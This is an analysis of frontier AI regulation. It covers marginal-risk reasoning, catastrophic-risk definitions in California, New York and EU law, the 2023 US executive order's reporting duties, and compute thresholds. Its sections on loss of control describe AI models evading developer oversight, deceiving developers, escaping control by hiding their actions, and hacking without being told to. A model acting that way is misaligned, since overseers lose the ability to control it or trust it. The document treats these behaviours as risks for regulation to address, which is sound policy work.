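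Koessler and colleagues say it is often unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and if so, whether it should include the company's own or only its competitors'. They also worry that if the baseline includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company might behave recklessly partly because it assumes that the others will.

The best reply is that the right baseline depends on the decision. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one prevents little, so a company deciding on a single release should compare it with what is available that day. A legislature deciding whether to regulate frontier developers as a group should compare today's risk with the risk if none of their models existed, which in the example means counting the whole rise from 1% to 2.6%. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly allow for more than one baseline,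 so the objection applies more to careless use of their method than to the method itself.

California's legislature chose a baseline that changes little as new models are released. The text of SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The baseline could still shift, because people can post a chatbot's answers on ordinary websites, which are arguably another source.

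### Putting numbers on it

Once there is a threat model, a simple formula gives the harm that an AI model adds:

Added harm per year = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

The expected harm a model adds each year is N(p₁ − p₀)H, where N is the number of attempts each year, p₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, p₁ is the chance with it, and H is the average harm from a success. If a duty averts a share e of that added harm, its yearly benefit is eN(p₁ − p₀)H.

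The numbers in these two examples are invented.

| | Biological attacks | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (N) | 10 | 10,000 |
| Chance of success without the model (p₀) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of success with the model (p₁) | 1.4% | 7% |
| Average harm (H) | 10,000 deaths | $1 million |
| Added successes per year | 0.04 | 200 |
| Added harm per year | 400 deaths | $200 million |

A rule that prevented a quarter of the harm would save, on average, 100 lives a year in the biological case and $50 million a year in the cyber case.

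In both cases the model makes attackers 40% more likely to succeed, so we can't judge the size of the problem from that figure alone. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend expressing marginal risk in absolute terms. They point out that a percentage rise in heart attacks would kill far more people than the same percentage rise in shark attacks.

The formula also assumes that the model doesn't change the number of attempts. If the prospect of AI help persuaded five more people a year to attempt a biological attack, there would be 15 attempts, each with a 1.4% chance of success, instead of 10 with a 1% chance. The added harm would be (15 × 0.014 − 10 × 0.01) × 10,000, or 1,100 deaths a year. A study that measures only how much a model helps each user would miss most of that increase.

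### Rare catastrophes and frequent losses

The two examples call for different duties, mainly because a regulator can learn from experience in only one of them. In the cyberattack example, about 500 attacks succeed each year without the model. Chance would typically move that number by about 20, so a rise to 700 would stand out within a year if victims reported the attacks. The regulator could introduce a duty, see whether the number fell, and change the duty if it didn't. Incident reporting is therefore especially useful, and victims can at least receive compensation.

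The 400 deaths a year are a long-run average. In most years nobody would die, but about once every 25 years the model would add a successful attack that killed 10,000 people. With 100 attempts in a decade, the chance that all of them would fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, without the model, and 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 24%, with it. A decade without a successful attack would therefore be weak evidence that the model was harmless. Thousands of people could die before clearer evidence emerged, so the useful duties are those that reduce the risk before an attack, such as testing, safeguards and protecting the weights. Incident reports could still help if they included failed attempts and near misses.

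Some regulators also treat one large disaster as worse than many small ones that kill as many people in total. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear standard under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. An average such as H doesn't capture this distinction, because it is the same whether every attack kills 10,000 people or one in a hundred kills a million and the rest kill no one.

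### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

Nobody has reliable values of N, p₀ or p₁ for biological attacks, and Fry's complaint about false precision applies to anyone who claims to have them. A regulator can still work backwards to calculate how much the model would have to raise an attack's chance of success for a duty to be worthwhile.

In the invented biological example, suppose that society is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death. Safeguards cost $100 million a year and avert half of the added harm. They are worthwhile if they prevent at least 10 deaths a year, so the model must add at least 20 deaths a year. It would do so if it raised the chance of success by only 0.02 percentage points. Withholding the model would avert all of the added harm but cost $10 billion a year in lost benefits. To be worthwhile, it would have to prevent at least 1,000 deaths a year, which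 requires a rise of one percentage point. If experts were confident that the true rise was between 0.1 and 0.8 points, the regulator could require the safeguards and leave the model on the market without a more exact estimate.

If the plausible range runs from zero to five points, the calculation isn't enough to decide whether to withhold the model. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund research first, and to consider further intervention once the uncertainty is smaller and the marginal risk has proved significant. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, stresses the precautionary principle when scientific data are too poor to assess a risk fully. It also says that measures should be proportionate to the risk. The disagreement is largely about whether it is worse to restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous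 one. When a mistake could kill thousands of people, there is a good case for a margin of safety, though not for every possible precaution.

### How much risk is acceptable?

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, when a risk falls between two such limits, operators must reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

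Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are in theory the ideal way to decide when an AI company must do more. Such thresholds would apply the same measure, such as expected deaths, to different dangers, and would stop a company from deciding what is acceptable after it has seen the results. But risk estimates are currently too unreliable for this. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on would-be attackers and on society's weak points. In the formula, a company may be able to measure part of p₁ − p₀, but it has little idea of N.

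A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. One remedy is to divide an attack into stages and ask separate assessors about each. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability that trigger a duty or safeguard, and using risk thresholds to help set them.

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't determine how much risk to accept. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make this choice, because the public bears the risk.

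### How the laws define the danger

The definition of "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 contains a short threat model. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
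- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The threshold for the number of victims is a political choice. An earlier draft set it at more than 100 deaths, according to the California State Assembly. According to the Assembly's later analysis of the final text, legislators merged a separate definition of dangerous capabilities into this one and added the exemption for public information.

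The part on cyberattacks is narrow, covering only attacks that a model carries out without "meaningful" human supervision. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises it as "autonomous crime". An attack that causes $2 billion in damage appears to fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directs the model through each stage, but is probably covered if the criminal gives an AI agent a target and leaves it to work. The legislature didn't define "meaningful", so cases between these two are likely to be unclear. The part on weapons has no condition about supervision, and plainly covers a model that helps a human.

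The single-incident rule also excludes frequent, moderate losses. In the invented example, the model adds 200 successful cyberattacks a year, each costing $1 million. Even 10,000 such attacks, costing $10 billion in total, wouldn't meet the definition unless they formed one incident. California's law therefore targets risks much closer to the biological example.

The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act uses nearly the same words for the harm, the three kinds of conduct and the exclusions. In both states, a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

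The EU's definition is much broader. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so thousands of moderate cyberattacks could well qualify. The Code of Practice is more specific, and providers that follow it must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

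| | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No fixed number |
| Weapons | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
| Cyber | Attacks by a model without meaningful human supervision | Cyber offence |
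| Loss of control | A model that evades its developer or user | Loss of control |
| Manipulation | No separate category | Harmful manipulation |

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a company to develop scenarios for each risk, gather evidence that doesn't depend on its own model (such as what other models on the market can do), test the model, and estimate the risk. The company must also define levels of risk in advance, justify which ones it considers acceptable, and estimate when its models will exceed the highest level they have reached so far. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend, except that the company makes the first choice about how much risk the public should bear. The AI Office sees the unredacted framework, so it can challenge that choice.

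### Duties that rest on loss of control

Loss of control appears in both the state and EU definitions, and the 2023 US executive order named it third, after weapons and cyberattacks. It differs from those two dangers because the model itself acts, and no person has to intend harm. The remaining obstacles to harm are the developer's monitoring and the limits on what the model can access.

Several duties in California and New York depend mainly on the risk of losing control of a model for their justification. A large developer's safety framework must cover the possibility that a model will evade oversight while the company uses it internally. Developers must also report when a loss of control causes harm or a model dangerously deceives them. The regular summaries of risks from internal use have a broader purpose, since an employee could also misuse a model, but they would be much harder to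 justify if loss of control were impossible.

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also covers loss of control (Pistillo, 2025). But Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, warns that policymakers have no shared, practical understanding of the term. This makes it hard to say exactly which events a rule on loss of control should cover.

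Some events belong to more than one category. If an AI agent hacks an outside organisation without being told to, the victim suffers a cyberattack, but the cause is a loss of control. Closer monitoring by the developer might prevent this, but checking customers' identities wouldn't.

The risk that a model will escape its developer's control also requires different evidence. Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their analysis as speculative. Koessler and colleagues treat rogue AI as a new risk, and cyberattacks as an existing risk that AI increases. Without the model, the chance that it will escape control is zero, so there is no baseline risk to subtract. Experiments that compare people with and without a chatbot can't measure this danger. Researchers have to study how models behave when they have the opportunity to evade their developers' control. If the comparison experiments showed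 that chatbots gave weapon makers no useful help, the case for biological safeguards would be weaker, but a developer would have just as much reason to report a model that had deceived it.

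## What did the 2023 US executive order require on account of biological and cyber risks?

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the federal government about their training plans, the security of their weights and the results of any red-teaming. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules under which cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models, and federal agencies to produce many studies and guidelines. Developers didn't have to run any particular test, add any safeguard or wait for approval before release. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

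### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

Section 3(k) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a dual-use foundation model by five conditions:

1. Its developer trained it on broad data.
2. It generally uses self-supervision, meaning that it learns by predicting some parts of its data from others, without people labelling examples.
3. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights.
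4. People can apply it in many different contexts.
5. It is very good at tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to become so.

The definition then gives three examples of the danger. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets. Or it might escape human control by deceiving people or hiding what it is doing.

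Both examples give little detail about the threat. The weapons example specifies an actor, the non-expert, and implies a comparison with how hard the task was before, but the order doesn't specify whether that means before any AI or before this particular model. The cyber example specifies no attacker and makes no comparison. Neither example sets a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, although California's law later did. The list is open-ended, so a model that helped an expert build a worse weapon could also have qualified.

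A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop people from using the dangerous ability. Paul Scharre explained in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a commentary by staff of the Washington think tank, that this is because a modification costing only a few hundred dollars can often remove a finished model's refusals. The clause therefore makes most sense for models whose weights someone could download or steal. For a model that stays on its developer's computers, the definition measures ability rather than risk. That suits a duty to report much better than a ban, because the government would want to know about both a dangerous ability and the safeguards around it.

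The fifth condition is also circular, because nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous until someone has tested it, and the government wanted the reports partly to see the test results. The order avoids this problem by placing the reporting duty on companies that develop, or show an intent to develop, "potential" dual-use foundation models, and it uses training compute to decide which models those are.

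### What the order required

Only developers, owners of large computing clusters and cloud providers faced new duties aimed directly at private companies' AI work. The cloud providers' duties depended on rules that the Commerce Department still had to write. Most of the order's other provisions on biological and cyber risks assigned work to government agencies.

| Section | Who had to act | What they had to do | Legal power | Main risk |
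|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2(a)–(b) | Developers; owners of large computing clusters | Report to the Commerce Department | Defense Production Act | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| 4.2(c)–(d) | Commerce Department, then cloud providers | Propose rules on reporting foreign customers and checking identities | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Cyberattacks from abroad |
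| 4.3 | Federal agencies | Assess risks to infrastructure; use AI to find and fix software flaws | President's authority over agencies | Cyberattacks and failures of infrastructure |
| 4.4(a) | Departments of Homeland Security and Defense | Study how AI could help weapon makers | President's authority over agencies | Weapons, above all biological ones |
| 4.4(b) | White House science office; agencies that fund research | Set up screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders | President's authority over agencies; conditions on research grants | Biological weapons |

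**Reports from developers.** The Defense Production Act lets a president direct industry, and demand information from it, for the sake of national defence. Presidents have used it routinely. When COVID-19 struck, for example, Trump invoked it to restrict medical exports and get more essential supplies made, as Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) noted. Under this power, the order told the Secretary of Commerce to require three kinds of information from developers within 90 days:

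- their current and planned training of these models, and how they protected that training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them;
- how each model performed in red-teaming, and what the company had done in response.

The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. Until the guidelines were ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on a model's ability to help people outside governments develop, acquire or use biological weapons; find and exploit software flaws; use software to influence real or virtual events; and copy or spread itself.

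The Commerce Department could set its own technical criteria for which models were covered. Until it did, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if their developers used mainly biological sequence data, such as protein or DNA sequences. Officials chose the 10²⁶ threshold to cover future models but no existing ones, according to Scharre, who cited leaked information that OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

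Owners had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast enough connections between its machines. Tim Fist, also of CNAS, estimated that such a cluster would need about 50,000 of the best chips then available. Running at a typical 30% of its full speed, it would complete 10²⁶ operations in 10²⁶ ÷ (0.3 × 10²⁰) seconds, or about 39 days.

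A foreign group can train a model without its own data centre by renting computing power from an American company. Fist put US firms' share of that market at 70% or more. The order told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring US cloud providers to report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. A second proposed rule would make providers ensure that foreign resellers verified their customers' identities and kept records of names, payments and internet addresses.

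Biden based the cloud rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president economic powers during a declared national emergency. His letter to Congress, printed in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), tied the rules to an emergency over malicious cyber activity declared in 2015, and the legal case for them did not involve biological weapons.

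Fist found a gap in the interim conditions for these reports. A provider had to report only if the model needed more than 10²⁶ operations and the cluster exceeded the capacity threshold. A customer could therefore avoid a report by renting a cluster half that size and training the same model in about 77 days instead of 39. Even a complete report needed to contain little more than the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, so officials could have used it to decide whom to watch but not to assess what the model could do.

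The order required agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, such as energy and water, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days and then every year. These included the risk that an operator's own use of AI would make its systems easier to attack or more likely to fail. Duties on frontier developers would not necessarily reduce that risk. The Treasury had to publish cybersecurity advice for banks and other financial institutions. The Department of Homeland Security had to include NIST's existing guidance on AI risk in its guidelines for infrastructure operators, and officials then had to take steps towards making suitable parts mandatory.

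The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security each had to run a pilot project that used AI to find and fix flaws in important government software. Once a flaw is fixed, attackers can't exploit it, whoever they are and however good their AI model is.

The order gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how AI could help people develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and how it could help counter them. The resulting report to the president had to identify which types of model might be dangerous and recommend how to regulate or oversee them. The Department of Defense had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Both studies were to come before any restrictions, much as Kapoor and colleagues recommended a few months later.

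The order also addressed the purchase of custom-made DNA and RNA, a step that would come after getting help from a chatbot. Researchers routinely buy this material, and synthesis screening means checking what they order and who they are. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy had to establish a screening framework, and agencies that fund life-sciences research then had to require grant recipients to buy from suppliers that followed it. Until then screening had been voluntary, and most but not all commercial suppliers had committed to it, according to CSET. CSET welcomed the change and thought the funding condition would cover most biological research, but pointed out that it wouldn't affect a lone attacker who had no federal grant. That is a serious gap, since the order's own definition refers to the risk from non-experts. Requiring every supplier to screen orders would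 have closed more of the gap, but CSET thought this would take further legislation.

### Companies had to disclose tests but not run them

The interim rules required companies to report the results of any tests for biological weapons risk but didn't require them to run such tests, so a company that tested more could have more to explain. Suppose two companies each trained a model above the threshold. One spent months testing whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon and got some worrying results, while the other didn't test for this at all. The first would have had to hand over its results, but the second would have had to describe only its training, its weights and whatever other tests it had run.

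The lack of a testing requirement probably mattered less than it might have, because the leading companies were already testing, and officials could have asked a company that reported no biological tests why it had run none. NIST's guidelines were also supposed to provide a common standard, although the order told NIST to help developers conduct red-teaming without requiring developers to do it. Roll Call described the order as codifying voluntary commitments that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies had made in July 2023, which slightly overstates what it required on testing.

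Scharre noted that the order also didn't specify what the government would do if it judged a company's safety measures inadequate, and that companies didn't need approval before releasing a model. Officials could have warned other agencies, pressed the company to delay, or asked Congress for new powers. But a company that reported an alarming result and released the model the next day would have complied with section 4.2(a).

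The order's light requirement had advantages for a government with little evidence about the risks. Scharre called all three dangers in the definition "somewhat speculative", but saw early signs of such abilities in the best models. His colleague Bill Drexel recalled that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told the Senate in July 2023 that AI could dramatically accelerate biological weapons work within two to three years. Drexel thought it remained to be seen whether that was true. Caleb Withers, also at CNAS, observed that disputes over how strict AI regulation should be often depend on how soon people expect acute dangers. Better testing and more sharing of information could help settle that question, and would be useful whoever was right.

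### Can uncertainty justify a duty to report?

A report can be worth its cost even if it will probably contain nothing alarming. Take some invented figures. Officials think there is a 1% chance that a new model would help weapon makers so much that, if nobody acted, the expected loss to society would be $10 billion. The expected loss is therefore $100 million. They can choose between two measures:

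| | Reports | Keeping the model from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the expected loss averted | 5% | 100% |
| Expected benefit | $5 million | $100 million |
| Cost | $1 million | $10 billion |
| Worth it? | Yes | No |

If officials believe there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, the reports are justified but withholding the model is not. Withholding it would be justified only if officials were certain of the danger, because only then would the expected loss reach $10 billion. The reports would be worth their cost if they averted just 1% of the expected loss. They can also help officials find out whether the probability is really 0.01% or 50%, and so whether a restriction might be worthwhile.

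However, this reasoning assumes the 5% figure, and reports avert harm only if somebody reads them, understands them and can act on them. So the lack of any stated response to a bad result was a weakness, even though the scheme aimed only to inform. Reports also create a security risk, because they gather in one place details of what the most capable models can do and how companies protect them, which would be very useful to a spy. The Commerce Department acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

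A reporting duty justified by officials' lack of knowledge should also become harder to justify as they learn more. If five years of reports showed no sign of danger, officials would have less reason to keep collecting them in the same detail, while clear evidence of danger would call for more than reporting. The order let the Commerce Department change the technical conditions for reporting, but it set no point at which the duty should end or be replaced by a stronger one.

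### Did the order reach specialised biology models?

The lower threshold of 10²³ operations was meant for biological AI tools, specialised models trained on biological data. Some predict the shapes of proteins and others help design new proteins. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says these tools have contributed to vaccine development and cancer therapy, but warns that design tools could also help create new viruses. Fist thought the lower threshold made a lot of sense because narrow biology models offered a fairly clear way to cause great harm in the near term.

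Most of these tools don't fit the order's definition. A model trained almost entirely on protein sequences hasn't learned from broad data in any ordinary sense. It can't write a contract or answer a history question, so it's hard to argue that people can use it in many different contexts. Most of these tools are also too small, since the definition requires at least tens of billions of parameters. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released after September 2024, found that most had between tens of millions and a few billion.

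The order's biological threshold can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, a model had to meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model and also pass the threshold, because section 4.2(a) covers only potential dual-use foundation models. The threshold would then have applied to almost no models. On the broad reading, it applied to any model trained mainly on biological sequences with enough compute, because section 4.2(b) uses the words "any model". The broad reading is more plausible, since drafters rarely write a special threshold that they expect to have no effect. But it means that the order placed duties on models outside the class it had defined, and a company that objected would have had a reasonable argument.

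Even on the broad reading, the threshold covered few models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified one biological model above the threshold when the rule was new, xTrimoPGLM-100B, which was trained using about 6 × 10²³ operations. Its developers were at Tsinghua University and a Chinese biotechnology company, so a US reporting duty was unlikely to apply to them. But more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, and the compute used to train such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so their successors could have crossed it within a year or two.

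Epoch AI also found a loophole in the biological threshold of 10²³ operations, which applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. A general model trained with 10²⁵ operations could learn from all of the roughly seven billion protein sequences in the main public databases, and they would still be a minority of its data. The model would be exempt from the biological threshold despite exceeding it a hundredfold, and it would remain below the general threshold of 10²⁶. Meta's Galactica, a language model trained partly on biological databases, had already passed 10²³ operations and was probably exempt for this reason.

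The reports were also poorly designed for these tools. In Epoch AI's later survey, only 2.3% of the models came with any evaluation of dangerous abilities, and 68% of those were frontier language models, which leaves about nine other models with an evaluation. A duty to disclose tests would have produced very little from developers who don't test. Many of them are university laboratories. Requiring these laboratories to run one suitable test might have been more informative, though also more of a burden.

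*AI and biosecurity* (2024) suggests a different scope, starting with biological models that used very large amounts of both compute (for example, more than 10²⁶ operations) and biological data, and those that used less compute but learned from especially sensitive data that isn't widely available. The second category could cover a small model with dangerous training data, which the order's threshold would miss, but deciding which data are sensitive is also difficult. The EU has a similar problem with definitions. According to Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now*, the Commission's guidelines seem to leave out biology models that pass the compute threshold, because they don't produce language, images or video.

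### What the government completed

On 26 January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, these models. Three days later the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had finished everything due within 90 days. Nine agencies had submitted risk assessments covering every critical infrastructure sector.

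Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, was more cautious. It tracked the order line by line until June 2024 and rated the reporting duty "in progress", partly because the department hadn't disclosed which companies the duty covered. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the reports had revealed anything about biological or cyber risks. Stanford HAI also noted resistance from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress.

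The cloud rules never went beyond a draft. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls at the Commerce Department, published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which would have made US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The law firm Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* stressed that the draft imposed no immediate obligations. In April 2024, NIST published drafts on managing the risks of generative AI and on developing it securely, but it was still preparing its red-teaming guidelines that June.

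### The proposed reporting rule

In September 2024 the bureau proposed to make its one-off survey a regular reporting requirement. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company would notify the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. Owners of large computing clusters would do the same. The bureau would then send questions about training, weights, red-teaming and other safety matters, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

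The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 technology companies, all well-resourced, exceeded the thresholds, and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the work. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. At an assumed $200 an hour, the total would be $1 million a year. The bureau had an interest in a low estimate, and answering technical questions about an unreleased model could easily take longer than it expected. But even ten times that amount would be a small cost for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

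In practice, the proposal dropped the part of the definition about danger, because a training run above 10²⁶ operations would trigger the duty whether or not anyone thought the model dangerous. The bureau left models trained mainly on biological data for a separate survey, so the rule itself would not have covered the specialised tools that had prompted the lower threshold.

The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, which concerns industry's ability to support national defence, so its proposal focused on military suppliers. The bureau first argued that these suppliers would need frontier models, that the models must work reliably in equipment such as aircraft and missile launchers, and that enemies must not be able to disable or manipulate them. It then turned to the danger that foreign adversaries or other groups would use the models to make weapons or attack computers. These are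 all sensible reasons to collect information, but most of them have little to do with protecting the public from people who use a chatbot to make weapons. A law written for frontier AI could have stated public protection as its purpose.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, the official in charge of the bureau, defended the proposal as a way to understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems. He compared it to the bureau's long-standing surveys of defence industries. The rule was still unfinished that November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

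### The revocation

Trump's first-day order, reprinted in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked 78 orders and memoranda. Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, but gives no reason specific to AI. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) gave one, describing existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. Neither order discusses whether AI could help people make biological weapons or attack computers, so we can infer very little from the revocation about the evidence on either risk.

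If the bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours was anywhere near right, it is hard to argue that the reporting duty alone held back innovation. But Biden's order covered much more than reporting, including employment, civil rights and consumer protection, and its critics could reasonably have objected to other parts.

The revocation didn't automatically undo everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Officials had to review all of those actions and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. Some of the biosecurity work also continued after the order was revoked, and the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) addresses the subject of the study the order had commissioned. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity remained in effect, so the cloud rules still had a legal basis even though the instruction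 to write them was gone. The voluntary review in Trump's June 2026 order gives agencies 30 days to examine a model before its public release, according to mattsbiodefense's *Five Things* (2026).

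## How can a rule pick out the models that carry the risk?

A law on frontier AI has to give companies a way to tell whether it applies to them. Legislators can base coverage on the amount of computing used to train a model, what the model can do in tests, or the size or spending of its developer. They can also let an agency decide case by case.

Bommasani and colleagues think a rule's purpose should determine the criterion it uses. To shield start-ups, a law can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. To discourage misuse of a dangerous ability, it can sort models by how well they perform at the relevant tasks, much as US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. But the ideal criterion may be impractical because it can be known only after training, experts disagree about how to measure it, or outsiders can't check the result.

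### Training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts by multiplying six, the number of weights used at each step, and the number of training tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example that fits this rule, in which 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10²² operations. The first three models below are invented examples. The fourth, GLM-5, is a real open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) and Tsinghua University.

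| Model | Weights in use | Training tokens | Operations | Lines it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large general model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | EU (10²⁵) and US states (10²⁶) |
| Large general model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | EU only |
| Biology model | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ | Only the 2023 order's line for biology models, and only just |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | Neither EU nor US states |

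The inputs for GLM-5 come from its developers' technical report, *GLM-5* (2026). The model has 744 billion weights but uses only 40 billion for any one token. Putting all 744 billion into the formula would give 1.3 × 10²⁶ and wrongly place GLM-5 over every line. The estimate leaves out the training that came afterwards, such as practice at coding tasks. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that industry observers put this later training at 10% to 20% of the total. At 20%, GLM-5's total would be about 8.6 × 10²⁴, still below the EU's line.

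Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend using training compute to pick out models largely on practical grounds. Companies plan large training runs carefully, so they know early whether a duty will apply and can protect the weights during training. A cloud provider can check the total by counting chips and hours, without seeing the data or the design. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so 10²⁶ operations would take about 530,000 of these chips running for a week. Renting that much computing cost roughly $70 million in 2024, so a threshold at that level left out most small companies. A developer can't use much less compute without getting a worse model, unless it finds a better method.

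Regulators mostly take companies' word for how much compute they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical check on reported compute in any of the jurisdictions it examined. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* considers it very unlikely that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie outright to the government about it. Creative accounting is a more realistic worry. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the definition of frontier AI in 2023, compare it to people in the US splitting up large payments because banks must report transactions above $10,000.

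Developers have plenty of room to decide how they count the computing used to train a model. They may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the extra computing counts in each case. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the computing used for synthetic data and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to update the measurement each time.

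### Does compute track risk?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called these thresholds "shortsighted" and likely to fail. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker also objected that the 2023 executive order's threshold rested on a belief about future models rather than on the risks of models already in use.

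Efficiency gains since then have strengthened Hooker's case. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks even though it probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New ways of training models to reason had cut the initial training needed to reach a given level of performance about tenfold. In Epoch AI's rough example, a company could spend $22 million on training to match a model that would otherwise have cost $202 million. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that a model using at most 16 billion weights at a time performed about as well as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion. If DeepSeek trained both on the same amount of data, the newer model needed a third of the compute or less.

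Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, also weakens the link. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the small model can inherit much of the larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision.

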